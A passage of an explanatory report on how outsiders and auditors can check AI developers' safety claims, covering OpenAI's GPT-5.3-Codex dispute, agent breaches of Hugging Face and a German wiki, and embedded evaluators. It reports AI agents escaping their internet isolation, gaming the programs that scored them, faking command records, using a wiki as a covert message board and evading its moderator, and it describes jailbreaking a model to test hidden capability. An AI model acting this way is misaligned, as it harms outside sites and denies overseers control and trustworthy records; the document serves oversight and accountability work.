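The Midas Project, for which Gallagher was writing, is a nonprofit that compares AI companies' conduct with their promises. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. The dispute is over a few lines in two OpenAI documents.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that describes each risk in one column and lists its safeguards in another. For a model with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. In the risk column, OpenAI writes that models able to bypass its controls could undermine its management of other risks "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy,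 the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI was monitoring internal use of the model, but not in real time, and wrote that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards against internal risks. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" in a note, and wrote that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy.

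The Midas Project's argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity and used it widely inside the company.
2. The framework requires misalignment safeguards for such a model.
3. OpenAI didn't have safeguards that met the required standard.
4. SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow its framework, so the release broke the law.

OpenAI rejected the second step. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company said it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI said its substitute tests had found no long-range autonomy and its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another nonprofit, said the wording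 didn't look ambiguous to him.

The Midas Project has the better reading of the table, because a reader who wants to know which safeguards apply will look in the column that lists them. OpenAI also published its narrower interpretation only when it released a model that benefited from it. Zach Stein-Perlman read the table the same way as the Midas Project in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, long before the dispute. But he added the word "probably", which gives some support to OpenAI's claim of ambiguity.

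The evidence on autonomy is less clear. According to the system card, US government testers found that the model was still making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours of analysis. That shows the model can keep working on a long task, but not that it could carry out an attack without direction.

The fourth step may be the weakest. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that this document, not the Preparedness Framework, is its framework under California's SB 53. The document is undated, and it isn't clear whether it applied in February 2026. If it did, OpenAI could have broken the Preparedness Framework without breaking SB 53. OpenAI mostly promises "appropriate" safeguards in the Frontier Governance Framework, so an outsider would find it harder to prove a breach.

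Even a proven breach wouldn't necessarily be a misrepresentation, because OpenAI described the monitoring gap in the same card. The Midas Project found it there. The most misleading passage is in the card's introduction, where OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for a High model. A reader who stopped there could reasonably have assumed that all the safeguards were in place.

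The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No authority was publicly known to have issued a finding or penalty by late November 2026. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had put its misalignment safeguards in place. The attack showed that the worry was serious, but a different model was mainly responsible, so the attack doesn't establish whether the February release broke a rule.

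### What ratings of safety frameworks measure

Some analysts rate companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover a company's commitments on identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and on how it organises its decisions. For example, a framework earns points for stating how much risk the company will accept and for giving internal auditors a role.

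Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve documents would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores don't just reflect an impossible standard. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

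These scores measure what companies promise, so Larkfield could earn high marks for its numerical threshold and its policy of testing without refusals and still publish the misleading 31. A vague framework would score lower but be easier to follow, so a company with a poor score may have a better record of compliance. Gallagher alleges that Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner document to satisfy SB 53. If so, California can't enforce the detailed commitments that earned Anthropic its rating.

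Broader ratings also consider what companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's use of outside testers. It also recommends that Anthropic replace thresholds defined in words with numerical ones, which would make comparisons like the Midas Project's easier. But raters who can't inspect a company's test logs would miss a result like Larkfield's 72.

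### Rerunning published tests

If Larkfield has published its biology questions, an analyst can rerun them on the customer version of L4. The analyst needs to record the date and version, repeat each question because answers vary, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

Suppose the analyst gets 31 useful answers and 57 refusals, as in the earlier example. If removing the refusals left L4's other answers unchanged, its score would be between 31 and 88. To reach the pass mark of 60, L4 would have to give useful answers to 29 of the 57 refused questions, or 51 percent. It gave useful answers to 72 percent of the questions it attempted. The analyst therefore has good reason to suspect that L4 is above the threshold, although it may have refused the questions it was worst at.

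A jailbreak that drew useful answers to 29 of the refused questions would prove that suspicion, but it would not show that Larkfield knew. If her jailbreaks fail, she has learned little, because someone else's might work.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes the kind of detail that Larkfield left out. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.2-Thinking seemed weaker on one biology test because it refused or gave a deliberately safe answer 30 percent of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes, a rule that would have given L4 a score of 88.

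But outsiders can't repeat that test, because OpenAI hasn't published the questions. It has a good reason to withhold them, since a model that had seen them in training could score well without having the ability being tested. One of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, CVE-Bench, is public, but OpenAI used only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. To check the reported score of 90 percent, an analyst would need to know which 34 it used.

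### How the Hugging Face breach became known

Analysts can also start from a harm and work backwards. They look for unexplained activity in the victim's records, such as server logs and edit histories, and try to connect it to a developer through timing, network addresses or the content of messages. These records can prove what happened to the victim and when, but they are weaker evidence of who was responsible and usually can't show what managers knew.

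Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 breach before the company responsible did. The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, having found the intrusion, discloses it |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
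| By July 25 | OpenAI has publicly acknowledged its role |
| August 26 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports |

According to OpenAI's summary, its models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then broke into parts of the company's own research systems and Hugging Face's. Turner, Scorah and Koch criticise OpenAI for disclosing the incident only after Hugging Face had. If OpenAI's dates are right, it couldn't have disclosed its role before July 20, and the delay is evidence of poor monitoring rather than concealment. But an outsider can't use the victim's logs to check when a company learned something.

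### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents had escaped their limits before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, agents that OpenAI had given timed research tasks were supposed only to read the internet, but they discovered that they could write to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it as a message board.

The site's moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and began deleting them, according to Business Today (2026). He had the evidence from the start, but it looked like spam. At one point he was removing about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400. When the agents worked out that he was deleting pages alphabetically, they made backups with names beginning "ZZZ". The edits stopped on June 22, but he spent another five weeks cleaning up.

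Sydney Von Arx, who runs the nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised activity by AI agents. They shared their report with Reuters, which published the story on September 4. Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, describe how the researchers connected more than 15,000 edits to OpenAI:

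- The edits came faster than a person could type, and concerned technical questions typical of AI tests.
- About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
- Public server logs traced much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses.
- OpenAI employees repeatedly visited the site after the episode.

Anyone can choose a username, and Microsoft's cloud has many customers, so neither fact proves much alone. The visits are better evidence because OpenAI's staff had little other reason to look at an obscure German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers concluded employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. OpenAI later confirmed that its agents had used the site, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026).

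The logs couldn't show when OpenAI's managers found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claims about its lawyers false. It said it had disclosed relevant incidents, and that the wiki activity didn't belong in a report on the Hugging Face breach because the two were unrelated.

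OpenAI's silence about the wiki wasn't in itself a misrepresentation. It would have become one if the company had told the public or an authority that there were no other incidents, or had implied this while knowing it was false. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents targeted other sites during the July breach, but it gave details only of the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9, again based on outsiders' research, that the agents had reached 12 more websites.

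This method would not expose Larkfield's score of 72 until somebody misused L4. Police might then find chat logs in which L4 helped to make a pathogen. The logs would contradict the card, but the pathogen might already have harmed people.

### Reading investor filings

Companies that sell shares to the public must describe their main risks, and they can be liable if those descriptions are wrong. An analyst can download a company's filing from EDGAR, compare it with the company's system cards, and compare each amended version with the previous one to see what changed. The SEC also publishes its letters questioning a filing, along with the company's answers, no sooner than 20 business days after it finishes its review.

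A filing proves what a company told investors on a particular date. In a California suit against five AI developers, nonprofits use one as evidence that the developers know how dangerous their technology is. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites Anthropic's amended filing of November 10, 2026. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. The warning shows that Anthropic had considered the risk, but it doesn't contradict any particular test result.

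A more specific sentence would be more useful. If Larkfield told investors that some internal tests had exceeded its thresholds, an analyst could compare that sentence with the card and ask which tests those were. Larkfield's lawyers might insist on this disclosure to protect the company from investors, even though the safety team had left the result out of the card.

### Short sellers

Outside analysis takes months, and somebody has to pay for it. A short seller hopes to cover the cost by borrowing a company's shares, selling them, and buying them back for less after publishing bad news. This doesn't work for a developer whose shares aren't publicly traded, and betting against a listed partner or supplier is a poor substitute.

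Short sellers often detect misstated accounts before the public does. Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misstated their accounts. Short selling in these companies rose steadily over the 19 months before the public found out, and rose most where the misconduct was worst. Companies with more short selling were also exposed sooner.

A short seller profits when the share price falls, even if the accusation is false. In *Short and Distort* (2020), Joshua Mitts examined 1,720 pseudonymous online attacks on listed companies between 2010 and 2017. Share prices typically fell and then sharply recovered, and the pattern of options trading suggested manipulation. Authors who lost credibility could start again under another name. Regulators should therefore give more weight to short sellers who sign their reports and publish evidence that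 others can check.

If Larkfield were listed, a short seller could jailbreak L4, bet against the shares and publish the model's answers. But trading on the score of 72 could be illegal insider dealing if an employee leaked it in breach of her duties and for a personal benefit.

### Watchdogs and OpenAI's subpoenas

Donor-funded groups can investigate private companies and harms that don't affect share prices. They don't profit when a company's shares fall, but they do need attention and donations, and a dramatic accusation brings in more of both than a report that a company kept its word. Their donors may also have their own interests. Readers can best protect themselves by checking the documents, as anyone can with the Midas Project's allegation.

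In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to ask who was behind some of these groups. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, had sued to stop OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company. In October NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Both groups had therefore been in conflict with the company before they criticised its release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

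Calvin said a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home, and that it demanded his private messages about SB 53, which Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the company's restructuring. Both groups denied that Musk had funded them.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode's brief supporting Musk's case raised legitimate questions about who funded Encode and whether it had coordinated with him. He called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

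OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether a competitor was paying its critics, but that doesn't explain why it needed Encode's messages about a state safety bill. Whatever the company intended, the requests may have discouraged employees from talking to watchdogs, because a group that has received a subpoena can't promise to keep every source's name secret. Johnston also said insurers had since refused to cover his group, which he blamed on the subpoena.

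### Terms of service and a research safe harbour

Larkfield's monitoring software can't distinguish an analyst who jailbreaks L4 to answer questions about pathogens from a criminal who does the same. The analyst therefore risks a ban or lawsuit, which many companies' terms of service allow. Breaking those terms probably isn't a federal crime in itself, since the Supreme Court narrowed the main computer crime law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but few academics want to test this in court.

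*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies make two promises to researchers. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue those who act in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The second, a technical safe harbour, is not to suspend their accounts for such work. Universities or other independent bodies could vet applicants to stop criminals from posing as researchers, and researchers could appeal against suspensions.

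This would make the biology test above much safer to run, but it wouldn't give the analyst Larkfield's logs.

Outside analysts also risk being sued for defamation over what they publish. In the United States, a well-known company that sues usually has to prove that the statement was false and that the writer knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. California lets defendants ask a court for early dismissal of weak suits over public debate and for their legal fees. English law is riskier for critics, because the writer normally has to prove that the statement was true or establish another defence, such as public interest.

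The analyst can safely write that Larkfield's card doesn't report the test that its framework requires, because anyone can confirm this. Larkfield is also hiding a failed test, but she has no proof of it. If she made that accusation and Larkfield sued her, she could ask the court to order the company to hand over its test logs.

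## Auditors and evaluators with company access

An auditor could see Larkfield's test logs without a court order if the company had agreed to share them or a law required it to. But she might still miss the score of 72, depending on what Larkfield had hired her to check.

### Audit, evaluation, certification and inspection

News reports tend to call any outside check on an AI company an audit, but the word covers four different jobs:

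- An audit compares claims or conduct with a stated standard. Larkfield's auditor might ask whether L4's system card reports the test that the safety framework requires.
- An evaluation measures a model or reconstructs an incident. An evaluator might test whether L4 can help a novice make a pathogen without ever reading the card.
- Certification is a formal statement that a product or company meets a standard. Customers and courts can then rely on the certificate without looking at the evidence.
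- In a government inspection, officials use legal powers to demand documents or test the product. The company can't choose the inspectors or send them home.

American officials mostly test AI models at developers' invitation. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Officials finished it by August, but the White House wouldn't say whether it would publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The European Commission has stronger powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model and conduct its own evaluation.

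### Five questions about independence

A developer can truthfully call an assessor independent because it has no stake in the company, and still control most of what the assessor does. Five questions show how much control it has:

- Who selects the auditor, and who can replace it?
- Who pays?
- What may the auditor see?
- What may it publish?
- Whom must it tell if it finds something wrong?

At a listed American company, a committee of the board selects the financial auditor and the company pays it. The auditor can ask for any record it needs, and can refuse to approve the accounts if the company withholds one. Its opinion appears in the annual report. Auditors with similar powers still approved false accounts at Enron and Wirecard, so access and publication aren't enough when the client controls the auditor's income. American law also sometimes requires a financial auditor to report what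 it finds to the government.

### The duty to report illegal acts

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It applies to firms that audit listed companies' accounts, and it works in steps:

1. If the auditor finds signs of an illegal act, it must work out whether the act probably happened and how it would affect the accounts.
2. It must tell managers and make sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
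3. The auditor must report formally to the board if the act materially affects the accounts, the company hasn't dealt with it properly, and the auditor expects to resign or change its usual opinion as a result.
4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't release it from this duty.

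Investors can't sue the auditor over what it reports in this way. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counted only about 30 such reports in the first seven years. That could mean companies usually fix the problem once the auditor threatens to report it, or that auditors avoid reaching the conclusion that would oblige them to report.

Suppose Larkfield is listed and its financial auditor learns of the 72 while checking whether the company might face lawsuits. The card may break California law, so the auditor would have to take the first two steps. Section 10A requires more only if the violation could materially affect the company's finances, however dangerous it is to the public. A $1 million fine is probably immaterial to a company with more than $500 million in revenue, so the duty would end with the audit committee unless the discovery put a major contract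 at risk or exposed Larkfield to a large claim from investors.

No AI evaluator is publicly known to have an equivalent duty to report. An evaluator may be free to publish what it finds, or to report a suspected violation in confidence under the trade-secret immunity, but nobody can punish it for staying silent. A duty would give honest evaluators some protection, since a developer could hardly blame them for obeying the law. It might also stop developers from inviting them in, so a reporting duty works best where the developer can't refuse an audit.

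### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit an annual environmental audit. The factories chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results of a different arrangement that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested with the state's pollution regulator.

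The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers left about half of them, chosen at random, under the old system. For the others they made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

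Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot). The engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so a few dishonest firms can't explain the old results.

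Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much factories normally differ), and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

Random assignment makes this unusually strong evidence that an auditor's incentives change what it reports. But the researchers introduced the first three changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

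### What could carry over to AI

The central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy proportional to their revenue, and a public agency could use it to pay the auditors. Auditors would then lose no income for reporting harsh findings.

Random assignment needs a large pool of auditors, but few organisations can judge whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a pathogen. If only three could, and two had a conflict of interest because they already advised Larkfield, a lottery would always pick the third. A specialist in reading a model's internal workings couldn't replace a biologist. Until the pool grows, an agency could choose the auditor itself and limit how many years one firm may audit the same developer.

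Repeat checks are promising but need adapting for AI tests. Suppose a second team reruns a random fifth of the tests that an auditor has approved. The team has a 20 percent chance of picking a single false result, and about a 67 percent chance of picking at least one if there are five (1 − 0.8⁵). But an AI test is less exact than a smoke measurement, and two honest graders may disagree about an answer. Paying auditors when their scores match the second team's would therefore be fair only for tests with clear marking rules.

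A bigger problem in Larkfield's case is that a team rechecking the tests on Larkfield's list will never find one that Larkfield left off, whereas Gujarat's engineers knew which chimneys to measure. The auditor would need a second record to compare with the list, such as the log of every computing job that used L4's weights. A job with no matching test would be a reason to ask questions.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry at OpenAI

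OpenAI brought in outsiders within weeks of discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined how the agents had behaved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their access in detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On July 29, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had encouraged them.

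The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in their drafts that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a larger set. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board where the agents had communicated. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

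To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. An auditor could check whether a company's list of safety tests is complete in much the same way.

They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked.

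About 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but future auditors may have to consider whether a model, as well as the company, has altered the evidence.

The inquiry had other limits. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Sol made mistakes, and about 5 percent of the attacking agents were copies of Sol. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough inquiry should also let investigators run every model involved and search its training data.

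OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the 91-page outside one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report, and verifying it wasn't part of their job. They had also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards, its investigation or its planned repairs, so their inquiry wouldn't have shown whether OpenAI had misdescribed any of these. The work was therefore an evaluation, not an audit of what OpenAI said about the breach. In October, staff from METR and Redwood filled part of this gap by spending three weeks attacking OpenAI's systems for monitoring its agents, and METR reported that they had found several new weaknesses.

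### Who controlled what the inquiry published

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the inquiry's report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited the investigators to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others. In return, they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything else important to their conclusions. They wrote that it hadn't, except where noted. Such a statement is an easy and useful safeguard, because it lets readers know when a company has cut something important, even if they can't know what it was.

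An auditor can feel pressure from a company that doesn't pay it. METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis and needs developers to keep inviting it. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from allowing future inquiries, and that this affected some of their "judgment calls" in drafting and negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions.

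A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted a neutral investigator with the access of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. That agency has the legal power to demand evidence, and airlines can't edit its conclusions.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

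On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Turner and colleagues quote Altman calling "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea". Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months, so they can watch a model change during training and see how staff use it before release. An evaluator who receives only the finished model may have a few weeks to test one version.

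In September, Anthropic announced that it was working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, on model evaluations. On October 15 it said it had started giving a METR team much broader access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, describes METR's terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can dispute these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess.

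METR is the only evaluator with such broad access. Anthropic plans three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow studies and need permission to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. If Larkfield used the same system, the evaluator best able to understand the 72 would need the company's consent to publish it.

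Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of government examiners who work permanently inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The day-to-day access may be similar, but Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its examiners and end their visit, and METR, unlike bank examiners, can't order the company to change its conduct.

### What OpenAI has contracted

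In November OpenAI announced its arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors have different jobs:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It is studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests missed, and assess whether the company's monitoring can catch it.
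- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient. In 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses their results to decide on a release.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's work could make models safer, but it is closer to technical help than to outside oversight. Transluce's planned study of release decisions is closest to what is needed in Larkfield's case. Someone who followed the L4 results from the laboratory to the release meeting would see both scores and could ask why only one was made public.

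Apollo's access terms at OpenAI are more restrictive than METR's at Anthropic. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that Apollo can see training data, code and unfinished versions of models, but only for the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may withhold information for security or technical reasons or to protect its intellectual property, though it has agreed not to do so just because the information is unfavourable. It can also limit which supporting evidence Apollo publishes. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the group can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, and calls this right essential.

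Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and thinks OpenAI chose good assessors, but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He has a point, because an ordinary employee doesn't need an agreed list of questions before investigating something. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so the access it gives next will be the fairest test of the promise. Staff may also be cautious with the assessors, since OpenAI dismissed its contact for the METR inquiry shortly before the pilot began.

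The table compares two of METR's inquiries with financial auditing and the Gujarat experiment.

| Question | Auditor of a listed US company | Auditor in the Gujarat experiment | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects it? | A committee of the board | A random draw | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The company | A central fund | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | No fee, under METR's usual policy |
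| What may it see? | Any record it needs for the accounts | The factory's emissions | Data that OpenAI supplied | About what Anthropic's risk teams see, with exceptions |
| What may it publish? | Its opinion on the accounts | A report to the regulator | Its report, after OpenAI's redactions | Its report, after narrow redactions that it can dispute |
| Whom must it tell? | The board, and sometimes the SEC | The regulator | No authority, as far as is known | No authority, as far as is known |

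METR's access at Anthropic compares well with a financial auditor's. But both developers chose their own evaluators, and neither evaluator is known to have a duty to report problems to the government.

### The auditor clause in the White House accord

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its main terms. Each company agrees to run internal controls on its models, to have an internal team check them, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

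Reporting to a board committee resembles the early steps of section 10A, but unlike section 10A, the accord doesn't require anyone to tell an authority if the committee ignores the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

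The clause covers controls and doesn't mention public claims. An auditor could truthfully report that Larkfield's filters worked as intended even if the company's system card misled its readers. Larkfield could also satisfy the clause with a narrow evaluation, because the clause allows either an auditor or an evaluator. Turner and colleagues argue that under voluntary self-policing, a company shares only what it wants to. The accord does at least give critics a written promise to hold the companies to, and OpenAI has cited the accord as one reason for its pilot.

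### What the law requires

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states with SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits. Most of the act's duties apply from 2028. Whether such an audit would catch Larkfield depends mainly on what it covers. An auditor who checks only whether Larkfield ran the tests in its framework could report that it had complied, since it did test L4 without refusals. To catch the misrepresentation, she would also have to compare the test results with the card.

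An early version of New York's RAISE Act included an annual audit, which legislators later dropped. The enacted law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Kodama and Chen describe it as close to California's SB 53, but with faster incident reporting and more detailed safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to working with third parties, and the developer must follow that framework. A developer that promises outside tests must therefore arrange them, though a vaguer promise would leave it more freedom.

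Two other California bills, as introduced in 2025, deal with certification and with auditors. SB 813 would let approved private bodies certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain a defense against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct by them. Neither bill would require developers to undergo audits. SB 813 also carries a risk, because if a private body had certified L4 on the basis of the 31, the certificate could have helped Larkfield defend itself against lawsuits from the people its model harmed.

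Companies that sign the European code of practice must generally engage qualified independent evaluators for each new frontier model. Kodama and Chen explain that these evaluators should get enough access, information, staff and computing power. The code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception could be a problem at Larkfield, because whether a model met it would depend partly on the company's own test results.

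The code is also part of the AI Act, which is about models that reach the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the Act's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin once a company places the model on the market. OpenAI said the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model, so those duties may not have covered it.

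A federal audit rule is possible but a long way off. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking her FRONTIER Act to require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author hadn't agreed to the changes.

### The argument for mandatory audits

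Supporters of mandatory audits rely on five premises:

1. Outsiders can't check many safety claims without evidence that only the developer has.
2. Developers won't reliably share that evidence when it would embarrass them.
3. An auditor with a legal right to the evidence could often tell whether a claim was true.
4. Developers would then make fewer false claims, or correct them sooner.
5. The benefits would outweigh the costs.

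The first premise is sound for closed models like L4. The second has become less obvious since Anthropic and OpenAI gave evaluators access without a law requiring it. But they did so after a summer of public incidents and on terms they negotiated, and Reuters reported that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies said they feared for their trade secrets, which is reasonable, but a developer with something to hide could ask for the same terms and give the same reason. Larkfield, for example, could welcome embedded evaluators and publish a generous access policy while leaving biology off the agreed list of questions.

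Critics of the third premise worry that an audit can give false assurance. If an auditor overlooks the 72 and approves the card, customers will trust the 31 more than before. The danger is greatest when the public thinks an audit covers more than it does, and companies encourage that belief. Before any audits had taken place under the accord, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

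A narrow audit would reduce this danger. An auditor can find out which tests the framework required, which ones the company ran, and whether the card reports the results fairly. Those are mostly questions about records, and answering them would have exposed Larkfield. An auditor can't yet certify that a frontier model is safe, because nobody knows how to test for every dangerous ability, so she should state plainly that her opinion covers the accuracy of the card and not the safety of the model.

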